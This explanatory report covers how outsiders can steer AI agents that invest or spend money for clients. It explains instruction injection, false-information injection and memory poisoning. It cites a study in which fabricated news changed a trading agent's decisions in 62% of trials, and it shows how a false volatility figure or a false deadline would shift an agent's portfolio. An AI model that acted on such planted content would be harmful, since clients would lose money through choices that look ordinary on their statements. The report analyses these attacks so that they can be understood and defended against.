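# How outsiders can steer the financial and planning decisions people delegate to AI agents

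## How an AI agent comes to make decisions about someone's money

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads information, uses tools and acts for someone. People and firms now give agents financial work, such as investing savings, trading shares, choosing suppliers and paying bills. The client is the person or organisation whose money or plan the agent handles. The agent has to read before it can act, and strangers wrote most of the material available to it, such as web pages, news stories, product listings and the notes attached to payments. Some of them would profit if the agent decided differently. Steering is when an outsider plants content to move the agent's choice away from what the client's goals call for.

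Software managed money before language models did. A robo-adviser is a regulated service that turns a client's questionnaire answers into a managed portfolio, typically by following rules that the firm's staff wrote in advance. Its advice must meet the legal requirement of suitability, which means fitting the client's goals, finances and attitude to risk. Posting an article that praises a fund can't affect the portfolio, because the software doesn't take in articles. An AI agent can start from the same answers, but it also searches the web and weighs what it finds. This research is much of the agent's appeal to clients, but it also lets strangers influence the agent's decisions through what they publish.

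### What the model has in front of it

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, and repeats this until it has produced an answer. The agent's software turns parts of that answer into actions, such as a web search or an order to a broker. The model's context is all the text available to it when it decides. For a financial agent, this includes the provider's standing instructions, the client's request, results from tools, retrieved pages, and notes from earlier conversations. It usually also includes a client profile, which is a record of the client's goals, finances, time horizon and attitude to risk.

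The software labels these parts, with one marker where the client's message begins and another where a web page begins. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. The model learned from training examples to give a client's words more authority than a web page's, but nothing in the computation enforces this tendency. A sentence about how much loss the client can bear may therefore affect the answer wherever it appears in the context. A language model receives all its text through a single channel, whereas a well-built bank database receives commands through one channel and customers' names through another, so that no name can run as a command. Developers have trained newer models to distinguish better between the client's words and other text, but such training gives no guarantee.

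The model also cannot check who wrote a passage. If a client pastes in an email from a salesman, the model receives the salesman's words labeled as the client's.

### A house deposit, four years away

Suppose a client with $40,000 in savings asks an agent to invest it, along with the $600 she saves each month, so that she has $70,000 for a house deposit in four years. Without any interest, she would have $68,800, so she needs only a small return. A suitable plan would use insured savings accounts, perhaps government bonds that mature before she buys, and few or no shares. Her time horizon, the date by which she needs the money, is short. Her risk tolerance, or how much risk she is willing to take, may be quite high. But her risk capacity, or how much loss she can afford given her income, savings and commitments, is low because she has no other savings to fall back on.

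Her request and her profile are the only parts of the process she writes herself. The agent puts them into its context along with whatever it has stored from earlier conversations. If it read a misleading page last month and saved a claim from it, the claim now enters the context as background knowledge. Memory poisoning is the planting of text that an agent stores and uses in later conversations.

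Next the agent looks for options. It retrieves savings-rate comparisons, fund pages, news and forum posts, nearly all written by people the client has never met, and many by people with something to sell. It also calls tools, such as one that reads her bank account and returns her balance and recent transactions, including notes that the other party to a payment may have written. A market-data tool may also pass on strangers' opinions indirectly. For example, the American broker Robinhood (2026) announced paid data apps for its customers' agents, including one that tracks emerging narratives in social-media posts about thousands of US stocks.

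The agent then compares the options and decides how to split the money between them. It takes in no new text at this step, but everything it took in earlier can affect the result. If the agent needs her approval, it writes a summary of the plan and its reasons. The summary draws on the same context as the plan, so outsiders' text can reach her too. If a false figure about a fund shaped the choice, the agent may well cite that figure as a reason, which makes her approval a weaker check than it seems.

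After the first order, the plan still has four years to run. An agent that reviews it monthly will read new pages and news 48 times before she buys the house, and each review gives outsiders another chance to plant something in what it reads.

### Telling steering from theft and from bias

Steering is harder to notice than theft. If a thief gets an agent to send money to the wrong account, the client's statement shows a payment she never wanted. If an outsider steers the agent into putting $24,000 of her savings into a share fund, the statement shows an ordinary investment. The fund is real, the order is valid, she owns what she paid for, and many honest advisers have put clients into share funds. If the fund then falls by 30%, she loses $7,200, a full year of her contributions, and she will probably blame the market. A company whose agent is steered to a more expensive supplier has the same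 problem, because there are always respectable reasons to prefer that supplier. Spending limits and separate accounts cap the damage in both cases, but they cannot show whether a permitted purchase was a poor one.

A poor choice can also come from the model or its provider. The model might favour famous companies because its training text mentions them more. The provider might have a conflict of interest and instruct its agent to favour the provider's own funds. Researchers can separate these causes from an outsider's influence by running the decision twice, with the same agent, client and question, but with the planted content in the context of only one run. The model's bias and the provider's favouritism are present in both runs, so a consistent difference between the runs is the effect of the planted content.

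Experiments on steering make this comparison. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave a stock-trading agent market data and news, recorded its decision, then added planted text and asked again, ten times for each combination in their main evaluation. Language models' answers usually vary a little at random, which could have been mistaken for a successful attack, so the researchers turned this variation off for the first decision and almost off for the rest. They counted an attack as successful if the action (buy, sell or hold) or the number of shares changed.

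The attack success rate is the share of trials in which planted content changed the outcome, as each study defines it. Wang and Saxena's version measures how much control a stranger's text has over a trade, so a change that happened to make the client money would still count. It does not measure whether the new choice suits the client, which is what matters to someone saving for a deposit.

No experiment settles whether some marketing counts as steering. Everyone expects a fund's website to praise the fund, and if the praise is true and the fund fits the client, an agent that acts on it has served her well. Slanted text that contains no outright falsehood is harder to classify. Steering is defined by how well the final choice fits the client's goals, so the same page could be ordinary marketing for one client and steering for another.

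### Instructions and information

Instruction injection, one of the two main kinds of planted content, is text that gives the agent instructions. This is what people usually mean by "prompt injection". As a harmless example, a recipe website could include a line asking any AI system that reads it to answer in rhyme. The injection succeeds if an agent asked for a soup recipe reads that line and gives the recipe in rhyme.

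Information injection is the planting of false or slanted facts, without any instructions, that an agent then uses as evidence. For example, a café's website might wrongly state that the café across the road is shut on Mondays. An agent that read this while booking a Monday breakfast would pick the first café, which would be a sensible choice given what it had read.

The two call for different defences. If a model never obeyed instructions it found on web pages, instruction injection would fail, but the café's trick would still work, because the client wants the agent to learn opening hours from web pages. The same goes for interest rates, fund fees and company news. Wang and Saxena point out that a trading agent is told to treat news as evidence and act on it, so an agent that acts on fake news is still following its instructions.

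Their results fit this account. Instruction injection changed the trading agent's decision in 14% of trials, and fabricated information did so in 62%. Their reference agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, and traded 15 US stocks. The researchers also tested GPT-5, which resisted fabricated facts no better than GPT-4o did, but it too is older than the GPT-6 models that brokers now offer. An agent built to trade on news is probably easy to mislead with false news, so the gap between the two rates could be narrower for an agent that manages a house deposit.

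### Who gains

Sellers are the most obvious beneficiaries of steering an agent. A shop wants the agent to choose its product, or to stop comparing prices before it finds a cheaper one. A supplier bidding for a company's business wants to look more reliable and less expensive overall than it is. A seller of instalment plans benefits in a subtler way if the agent applies a high discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down the value of future money. The higher the rate, the less weight the agent gives to next year's repayments.

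A fund promoter wants people to move their savings from the bank into the fund. For the client with the house deposit, that means making the fund look safer than it is, or making her seem richer, more willing to take risks or able to wait longer for her money. A fund that charges 1% a year would earn $240 a year on her $24,000, hardly enough to justify the effort of deceiving one careful saver. But one web page can reach every agent that retrieves it, and the fees from 10,000 such clients would total $2.4 million a year.

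People who already hold a stock want agents to buy it so that they can sell at a higher price. Short sellers, who have bet that the price will fall, want agents to sell. Rival bidders want a client's agent to offer too little, wait too long or drop out. Other buyers will want the same from our client's agent once she has her deposit and starts making offers on houses.

The attacker in Wang and Saxena's study needs only a public social-media account, and has no access to the agent's code and doesn't know which model it runs on.

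### Products in use in late 2026

The best-known consumer agents are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the security specialist Hed Kovetz says such agents read a user's email, order goods and pay bills. He would like the help but does not trust any commercial agent with his bank details, partly because outsiders could exploit it. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* cites an Axios report that large American banks are moving to contain the agents that appear in customers' accounts.

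Brokers have gone further and now support agents directly. In May 2026, Robinhood let customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services. On 29 September it announced agents inside its own app, which need no technical setup. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) describes watching a demonstration in which the user chose among two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Roberts put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers, while Robinhood promised the service "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. The agent can spend only what the customer moves into a separate account, and the customer approves each trade unless they switch that setting off.

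By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. That figure includes uses of market-data tools as well as trading tools, although Roberts describes it as transactions. The average is up to 200 uses per account per day, far more often than a person would check a portfolio. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors on 27 October that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to a transcript from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is still a modest sum, less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform.

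Roberts reports that Public.com, eToro and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents. Coinbase launched its service in June 2026, and the German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to the major AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

Interactive Brokers, a large American broker, moved from supervised to unsupervised AI trading in under five months. On 1 June, Interactive Brokers (2026) announced a link to Anthropic's Claude and stressed that the client approves every trade. On 28 July, it extended the link to nearly any AI tool that supports MCP, but clients still had to review each instruction and turn it into an order themselves. On 21 October, it introduced what it calls autonomous trading, in which a connected AI monitors more than 75,000 stocks, options and exchange-traded funds and submits trades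 based on criteria the client has defined. Bulusu (2026) reported the next day, in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, that clients using it no longer have to approve each trade.

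## Risk: what sets it, and how far the advice follows one line about the client

The biggest risk decision in most savings plans is how to split the money between stocks and safe assets. In 1969 the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson each worked out a short formula for the best split between one risky asset and one riskless one. Most of its terms are ones an outsider could misstate to change the split.

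### The formula for the stock share

The formula is:

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here w is the share of the investor's wealth in stocks, μ is the expected yearly return on stocks, and r is the return on the riskless asset. The excess return, μ − r, is the reward for taking the risk. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly return on stocks, which measures how far returns usually stray from their average. The investor's risk aversion is γ, so a client with a high risk tolerance has a low γ.

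*Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, a set of notes from Johns Hopkins University, derives the formula by reducing the investor's problem to choosing the w that makes this expression as large as possible:

w(μ − r) − ½γw²σ²

The first part is the extra return from holding stocks, which grows in proportion to w. The second part is this investor's penalty for risk, which grows with the square of w. Each further dollar in stocks therefore adds a larger penalty than the one before. The best share is where another dollar would add as much penalty as return, which happens when μ − r = γwσ². Dividing both sides by γσ² gives the formula.

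Suppose stocks return 5 percentage points a year more than the riskless asset, their volatility is 18%, and the client's γ is 4. The share in stocks is then 0.05 / (4 × 0.18²), or 39%. A bolder client with a γ of 2 should hold 77%. If γ is 4 but a false fund page leads the agent to use a volatility of 12.7%, the share is also about 77%, because the square of 12.7% is about half the square of 18%. Doubling the excess return has the same effect.

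| What the agent works from | Excess return | Volatility | γ | Stock share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 5% | 18% | 4 | 39% |
| A client who seems bolder than she is | 5% | 18% | 2 | 77% |
| Stocks that seem steadier than they are | 5% | 12.7% | 4 | 77% |
| Stocks that seem more profitable than they are | 10% | 18% | 4 | 77% |

An outsider can therefore get the same portfolio by misdescribing either the client or the asset. A provider that checks the agent's work against the client profile will catch only a misdescribed client, because when the false figure is about the asset, the profile is intact and the agent has applied it correctly.

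False claims about volatility are easier to check than false claims about returns. Anyone with a fund's price history can compute its past volatility, but an expected return is a forecast, which nobody can prove wrong when it is published. Even small errors in volatility matter, because understating it by a tenth raises the stock share by almost a quarter.

For a client with $40,000, raising the share in stocks from 39% to 77% puts about $15,400 more into the market, and a 30% fall would then cost her about $4,600 more. The higher expected return doesn't make up for this. If the true volatility is 18% and her γ is 4, the two parts of the expression above cancel out at a share of 77%, so by her own standards she would do just as well with no stocks.

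The formula needs strong assumptions. The investor must have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that she would want the same share in stocks whether she was rich or poor. Returns must be lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. She must have no wages and face no risk outside the stock market, such as a large medical bill. Unless she can adjust her portfolio continuously, the formula is only a close approximation. Merton (1971) later noted that his explicit rules came from assuming constant relative or constant absolute risk aversion.

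The formula includes neither wealth nor time horizon, so it is a poor guide for the client saving for a house deposit. Her short time horizon and low risk capacity have to be added as separate limits or as a much higher γ. Safe wages are easier to include, because a secure future income is equivalent to extra wealth today. But an agent that overestimates her salary would then put more of her current savings into stocks.

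Even with honest inputs, the formula can give answers that few people would follow. Another version of *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* uses an excess return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, roughly in line with American history, and a γ of 2. With these inputs, the formula puts the investor's entire wealth in stocks.

### How much one answer matters

A language model probably doesn't use this formula when it recommends a portfolio. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) found that 89% to 100% of the percentages in models' portfolios were multiples of five, which suggests that the models use rules of thumb. They wanted to know which of a client's details those rules depend on.

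The researchers had four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano) build portfolios from a menu of 20 products for 1,000 synthetic clients. They varied the clients' age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline, risk tolerance and other details almost independently, so that they could separate the effect of each. They then fitted surrogate models, simple statistical models that predict a language model's allocations from the client's details. When a surrogate predicts well, it shows how much each detail contributes.

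Ross and Lo summarised the result with a concentration index, which is the sum of the squares of each detail's share of the predictive weight. The index is 1 if a single detail has all the weight, and close to 0 if many details share it equally. For GPT-4o's stock allocations it was 0.78, nearly all of which came from risk tolerance, with 88% of the weight (0.88 squared is about 0.77).

The paper reports that risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight in most of the models. Its detailed figures for stocks are 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano and, slightly below that range, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 53.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Age and investment timeline mattered much less, and income hardly at all. Other parts of the portfolio depended on other details. For example, the cash share GPT-5.4 recommended depended most on the client's existing liquid assets, though these carried only 30% of the weight.

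Ross and Lo also tested the models with web search, which is closer to how an agent works. When the prompt only offered or encouraged searching, the model searched for fewer than 1% of clients, so they made it compulsory. Searching lowered the weight of risk tolerance in stock allocations by 4 to 7 percentage points for three of the models and raised it by 9 for GPT-5.4 Mini. It also made different clients' portfolios more alike in all three GPT-5.4 models. Ross and Lo suggest that the search results drew the recommendations towards a common set of current products. If so, web pages that nobody had planted or altered to steer the advice were displacing some of what clients had said about themselves.

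*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and used data from real people. The US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009, and both times asked them to pick one of four statements about how much financial risk they would take. In 2009, 41% picked a different statement. The researchers gave seven models the details of 800 of these households twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

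Where the answer had changed, the recommended stock share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

| Model | Change when the risk answer changed (points) | Change when the same prompt was repeated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 | 1.0 |
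| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 | 0.6 |

The researchers queried these recent models in October 2026, and Robinhood's demonstration of its trading agents includes one of them, GPT-6 Luna. For a client with $40,000, the change would be about $9,600 to $14,000. Neither telling the model that it must act in the client's best interest nor reducing the randomness in its answers made much difference.

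In another test, Bakshi and colleagues tried every answer from 0 to 10 for each of 100 households. The recommended share of stocks was 48 to 72 points higher at 10 than at 0. For clients who answered 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks, whatever the client's age or wealth. Each step on the scale moved the recommended share by 8.4 points for clients under 40 but by only 5.2 for those 60 and over, because the models capped how much they would put into stocks for older clients.

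Neither of these studies included an attacker. They measure how sensitive the advice is to one input, which shows how much an outsider would gain by changing that input but not how often an outsider could change it. Bakshi and colleagues put the changed answer in the client's own profile, which a model has good reason to trust. A claim about the client on a stranger's web page would conflict with the profile, and the model might well ignore it. Experiments with falsified risk scores do include an attacker, so they come closer to showing whether a model would act on false information from an outsider.

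### Whether the advice ought to follow the answer

Advice arguably should follow the client's stated risk tolerance, since a model that gave a cautious client and a bold one the same portfolio would be worse. The formula also depends on risk tolerance, and halving γ doubles the stock share. Fieberg and colleagues, whom Ross and Lo cite, found the same dependence in a larger group of models and thought it broadly appropriate.

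Ross and Lo reply that suitable advice has to consider capacity as well as willingness. If the client with the house deposit says she is happy to take risks, an agent that relies mainly on that answer will put too much of her money in stocks, even if no one has tampered with the agent. Their surrogates show that a single answer predicts most of the stock allocation, which is hard to reconcile with advice that weighs several factors. They do not show how often agents allocate too much to stocks, because no one knows the correct portfolio for each synthetic client.

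Bakshi and colleagues accept that advice should respond to the answer, and ask how far. People's answers are noisy. Someone may tick a different box because of their mood or something they read that morning. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers, which the researchers use as a measure of reliability (ρ), was 0.47. The other facts in the profile, such as age and income, predicted 21% of the variation in the answers (R²). Classical test theory, a branch of statistics for handling imperfect measurements, then gives the fraction of a change in the answer that an adviser should take at face value:

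λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If the client ticks a box one level bolder than before, the adviser's estimate of her attitude should rise by only a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. The comparison depends on several assumptions. One is that a model told the answer is very reliable responds as it would to the client's true attitude. Some people's attitudes had also really changed, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews. If the answer's reliability were 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice would move by about the right amount, and the other six models' advice would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it should.

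Human advisers also follow a client's declared risk tolerance, but apparently less closely. Bakshi and colleagues cite a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice responded to it about three times as strongly as human advisers' advice did.

The researchers tried the obvious remedy of adding one line to tell the model that the client's answer was unreliable. This made the advice steadier for most models, but it also moved all clients towards a middling portfolio. Clients who had refused to take any financial risk got an average of 22% in stocks, up from 4%. For those who meant what they said, the line overrode a clear instruction. The result also matters for steering, because the line shifted the advice this much just by casting doubt on the client's answer, without changing any fact about the client or the investments. However, the line was in the researchers'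 own prompt, and a model might give it less weight if it appeared on a web page.

Asking the client worked much better than the line about unreliable answers, which had cut the response to both mistakes and real changes by about half. In a scripted test with 200 households, the model had the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away. When it gave advice at once, its recommended stock share moved by an average of 33.5 points. When it first asked about the difference and the client said she had picked the wrong statement, the share moved by only 1.9 points. When she confirmed that she had changed her mind, the advice moved slightly more than it did without the question.

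The researchers call this a best case because they supplied the question and the scripted clients replied clearly. Real clients may be vaguer, and an agent may not ask. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as an actual exchange, which suggests that a model responds to the text of a confirmation wherever it comes from. To defend against steering, the question and the client's reply would therefore have to travel by a route that outsiders can't write to. Asking would also help only when someone has misdescribed the client, for example by saying she has become bolder. She is unlikely to know whether a fund's volatility is 12.7% or 18%.

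### The model's own attitude to risk

When a client says little about risk, the agent relies on the model's own tendencies. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, repeatedly gave a standard investor questionnaire to GPT, Gemini and Llama models. All the models gave answers typical of long-term investors, which would not suit someone buying a house in four years. GPT's answers were moderately aggressive and varied the most, Gemini's were moderate and very consistent, and Llama's were more conservative. Assigning a persona with a particular age, wealth and investment experience changed the answers, by amounts that differed between models.

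Newer models seem harder to shift with wording alone. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. A risk-neutral model's choice is based only on the average payoff, so its certainty equivalent is around 10 tokens, while a cautious model's is lower.

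The researchers then reworded the question in 37 ways, and separately added 31 sentences that should have made no difference, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. Leaving aside the most extreme fifth of the results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move at all, and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved by less than a hundredth of a token. Claude Opus 5 moved by about 0.9 of a token. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its scores measure variation, so Opus 5's high scores mean the opposite.)

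Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they increasingly just calculate the expected value. GPT-4.1 was clearly risk-averse, with a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.6 had one of 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral. A calculation gives the same result however someone words the question. That helps against emotional or slanted wording, but it may make false numbers more dangerous. In the formula, a risk-neutral investor has a γ of zero, so risk doesn't limit the stock share, and the investor picks whichever of two funds has the higher expected return. An agent that reasoned this way would probably follow whatever return figure it had found. The researchers warn that choices between simple gambles may not predict what agents do in practice.

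The models were also not always risk-neutral. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept for certainty rose from about 5% to 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from zero to about 8%. A client who tests an agent with a small sum could therefore find it more cautious with a large one. Some models were also more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no difference.

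The models' choices were less stable in realistic stories than in bare gambles when the stories didn't specify the model's goal. In some of these stories, most of the instability came from adding a line that told the model to maximise a particular quantity. The same models' choices barely changed when the story described a serious consequence of a bad result, such as a bridge closing. Clearly stating what the client can't afford to lose might also make an agent's choices more stable, but the experiment did not test financial advice.

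Emotional framing had a much stronger effect on a small model. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, an open model far smaller than those behind commercial agents. In its neutral state, the model gambled almost exactly when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure payment. When prompted to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Anger made it gamble even when the average payoff was lower than the sure payment. Softer wording did not reliably weaken the effect.

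These prompts were requests to simulate an emotion, so they were closer to instructions than to information. The results do not show that reading an alarming news story would have the same effect on an agent. An outsider using this method would have to rely on instruction injection. In the study, step-by-step reasoning made the model more rational in neutral conditions but also more responsive to the emotional prompts.

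Tak and colleagues also changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, which shifted its choices more gradually. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) developed a more precise version of this technique, called steering, for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model from 2024. They had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles to map its preferences, then used regression to find the pattern of activations that correlated with those preferences. Adding the pattern while the model was choosing made it take more risks, and subtracting it made it more cautious.

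An outsider who only supplies text cannot do this, because it requires control of the computer that runs the model. The provider could do it, and so could anyone who distributes an altered copy of an open model. The finding relevant to outsiders is that a model's attitude to risk is internal and can change without any change to the client profile.

### Portfolios without an attacker

Models also recommend some investments disproportionately when no outsider has promoted them. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for people of different ages and attitudes to risk, and compared the answers with a fund that tracks the world stock market. More than 93% of the recommended stock holdings were American, against 59% in the world fund. The models put over half of the money into single stocks or actively managed funds,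 and their portfolios had higher charges than the world fund. Up to 28% went into the three stocks traded most heavily over the previous three months, compared with 9% in the world fund.

The extra risk here comes mostly from concentration. The benchmark consists entirely of stocks, so the study does not show that the models recommended putting too much money in stocks overall. Despite this concentration, the risk-adjusted returns of ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios over the following 18 months were not significantly different from the benchmark's, probably because technology stocks did well. Copilot's were worse than the benchmark's. A prompt asking ChatGPT to avoid common investment mistakes removed the excess of recently popular stocks, but about 80% of the stock holdings were still American. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed similar biases.

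Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, put 16,200 questions to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to see which products they preferred, and repeated each question several times. They measured bias with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally and approaches 1 if it concentrates on a few. The average index was above 0.9. Qwen-Plus put nearly 32% of its stock allocation into Apple, and Microsoft was among the top three stocks for every model. Four kinds of prompt meant to reduce the bias lowered the index by an average of only 0.02.

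All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may favour different investments. Any such preference makes an obscure fund harder to promote, and a promoter of Microsoft shares could take credit for recommendations the models were already making.

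## Time: discount rates, deadlines and how models weigh now against later

The formula for the stock share leaves out the date when the client needs her money, and many savings decisions depend on that date. Economists compare sums that arrive at different times by converting each one to its present value, the amount today that the client would find equally good. An outsider who changes the inputs to this conversion could get an agent to spend money the client meant to save, or to lock up money she will soon need.

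### Present value

For a sum F that arrives in t years, and a yearly discount rate r, the present value is:

PV = F / (1 + r)ᵗ

Suppose a client can take $1,000 out of a savings plan now, or leave it there and receive $1,500 in five years. If her discount rate is 3%, the $1,500 is worth $1,294 today, so she should wait. If her rate is 12%, it is worth only $851, and she should take the $1,000. The two options are worth the same at a discount rate of about 8.4%, because $1,000 growing at that rate reaches $1,500 in five years.

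Her rate depends partly on temperament, but it should also reflect what else she could do with the money. If the best safe account pays 3%, $1,000 taken now would grow to only $1,159. If she owes $1,000 on a credit card at 20%, taking the money now clears a debt that would otherwise grow to almost $2,500. An agent therefore needs facts about the market as well as the client, and it gets many of the market facts from web pages.

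This formula is an example of exponential discounting, in which every extra year of waiting reduces a sum's value by the same proportion. People's choices usually fit hyperbolic discounting better:

PV = F / (1 + kt)

Here k measures impatience, and value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose a client with a k of 0.12 a year can have $1,000 now or $1,500 in five years. The later payment is worth $938 to her today, so she takes the $1,000. If both payments were ten years further away, she would value the smaller at $455 and the larger at $536, and would plan to wait for the larger. Ten years later, when the $1,000 was available immediately, she would change her mind. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference in this way. An agent that discounted hyperbolically could draw up a sensible long-term plan and then abandon it at a monthly review, even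 if no outsider had influenced it.

### Why the deadline is separate

A patient client can still have a deadline. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) treats the time horizon as a constraint, so choosing an option that can't deliver by the deadline is incoherent, however large the reward. A client who is buying a house in four years should turn down $1,500 in five years, even if her discount rate is only 3%, because the money would arrive too late for the deposit.

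The discount rate matters most for distant goals. Raising it from 3% to 5% cuts the present value of $10,000 due in 30 years from $4,120 to $2,314, but cuts that of $10,000 due in four years only from $8,885 to $8,227. A false rate would therefore harm someone saving for retirement more than a house buyer, who is more at risk from a false deadline.

The table shows what could happen to the $1,000 or $1,500 choice if an outsider altered each input.

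| What the outsider changes | What the agent does | Harm to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Rate raised from 3% to 12% | Takes $1,000 now | Early withdrawal, which costs her $294 in present value |
| Rate lowered from 12% to 3% | Waits five years | Money locked up while expensive debts grow |
| Deadline moved from four years to six | Waits five years | No money when she needs it |
| Deadline moved from six years to four | Takes $1,000 now | Under-saving, because she misses the larger sum |
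| Later payment inflated from $1,100 to $1,500 | Waits five years | Money locked up for a sum worth $949 today at 3% |
| False urgency | Acts before comparing the options | Whatever a comparison would have prevented |

An outsider can change the discount rate an agent uses without mentioning discount rates. A web page that exaggerated inflation, or the interest paid on other accounts, would make waiting look worse. As with a false volatility figure, the agent would still have applied an unaltered client profile correctly.

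### How patient the models are

Without steering, models tend to give patient financial advice. According to *AI Financial Advice* (2026), following this advice would give most people larger savings buffers, but it implies unusually high patience and relies on simple rules for saving and withdrawing.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measured models' patience in *EconEvals* by asking 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They varied the larger sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions. They found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The overall rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some models' rates varied considerably with the delay.

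| Model | Rate at one month | Rate at one year | Rate at five years | Likely choice: $1,000 now or $1,500 in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | Wait |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | Wait |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | Wait |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | Wait |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% | Take it now |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | Take it now |
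| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | Take it now |

The last column applies each model's five-year rate to the example above. A client who states no preference could get opposite advice from two models of the same generation. The two models at 9.0% are so close to the break-even point that a small influence might reverse their advice.

GPT-5's discount rates stay nearly flat as the delay grows, as exponential discounting requires. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates fall, the hyperbolic pattern, although Fish and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an allowance for the trouble of waiting. In one trial, Gemini chose $100 over $105 a month later and gave three reasons: the payer might default, the user might need cash, and $5 was too little to wait for. The first two are claims about the payer and the user, and an outsider could supply false evidence for either.

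Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. People in an earlier study had a discount rate, k, of about 0.013 a day, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 to them. Claude and Gemini both had a k of 0.0016, so they valued the same $100 at about $95. The models were far more patient than the people, but their rate still amounts to 58% over the first year, well above any rate in *EconEvals*. A model's apparent patience evidently depends a lot on the form of the question.

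The researchers tested small models further and found their patience unreliable. They raised the later sum until the model chose to wait, up to 20 times the immediate sum. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched to waiting on 26 of the 27 questions. With step-by-step reasoning, it switched on only 10. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, having cited inflation as a reason when the later sum was $85. In another case, its answer changed when the later sum rose from $924 to $925, though both times it had argued for taking the money now, with almost identical reasoning.

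Tak and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, including several reasoning variants, did not respond to delays and rewards as discounting predicts. Fish and colleagues found more consistent choices, and newer models tended to be more consistent. Outsiders would probably find it easy to change an inconsistent model's choices but hard to steer them in a chosen direction.

### Whether models respect a deadline

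Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested the effect of deadlines by giving each of 30 models 960 investment prompts. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Some prompts set a deadline for when the money had to be useful, from one month to 50 years away, and others set none. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time.

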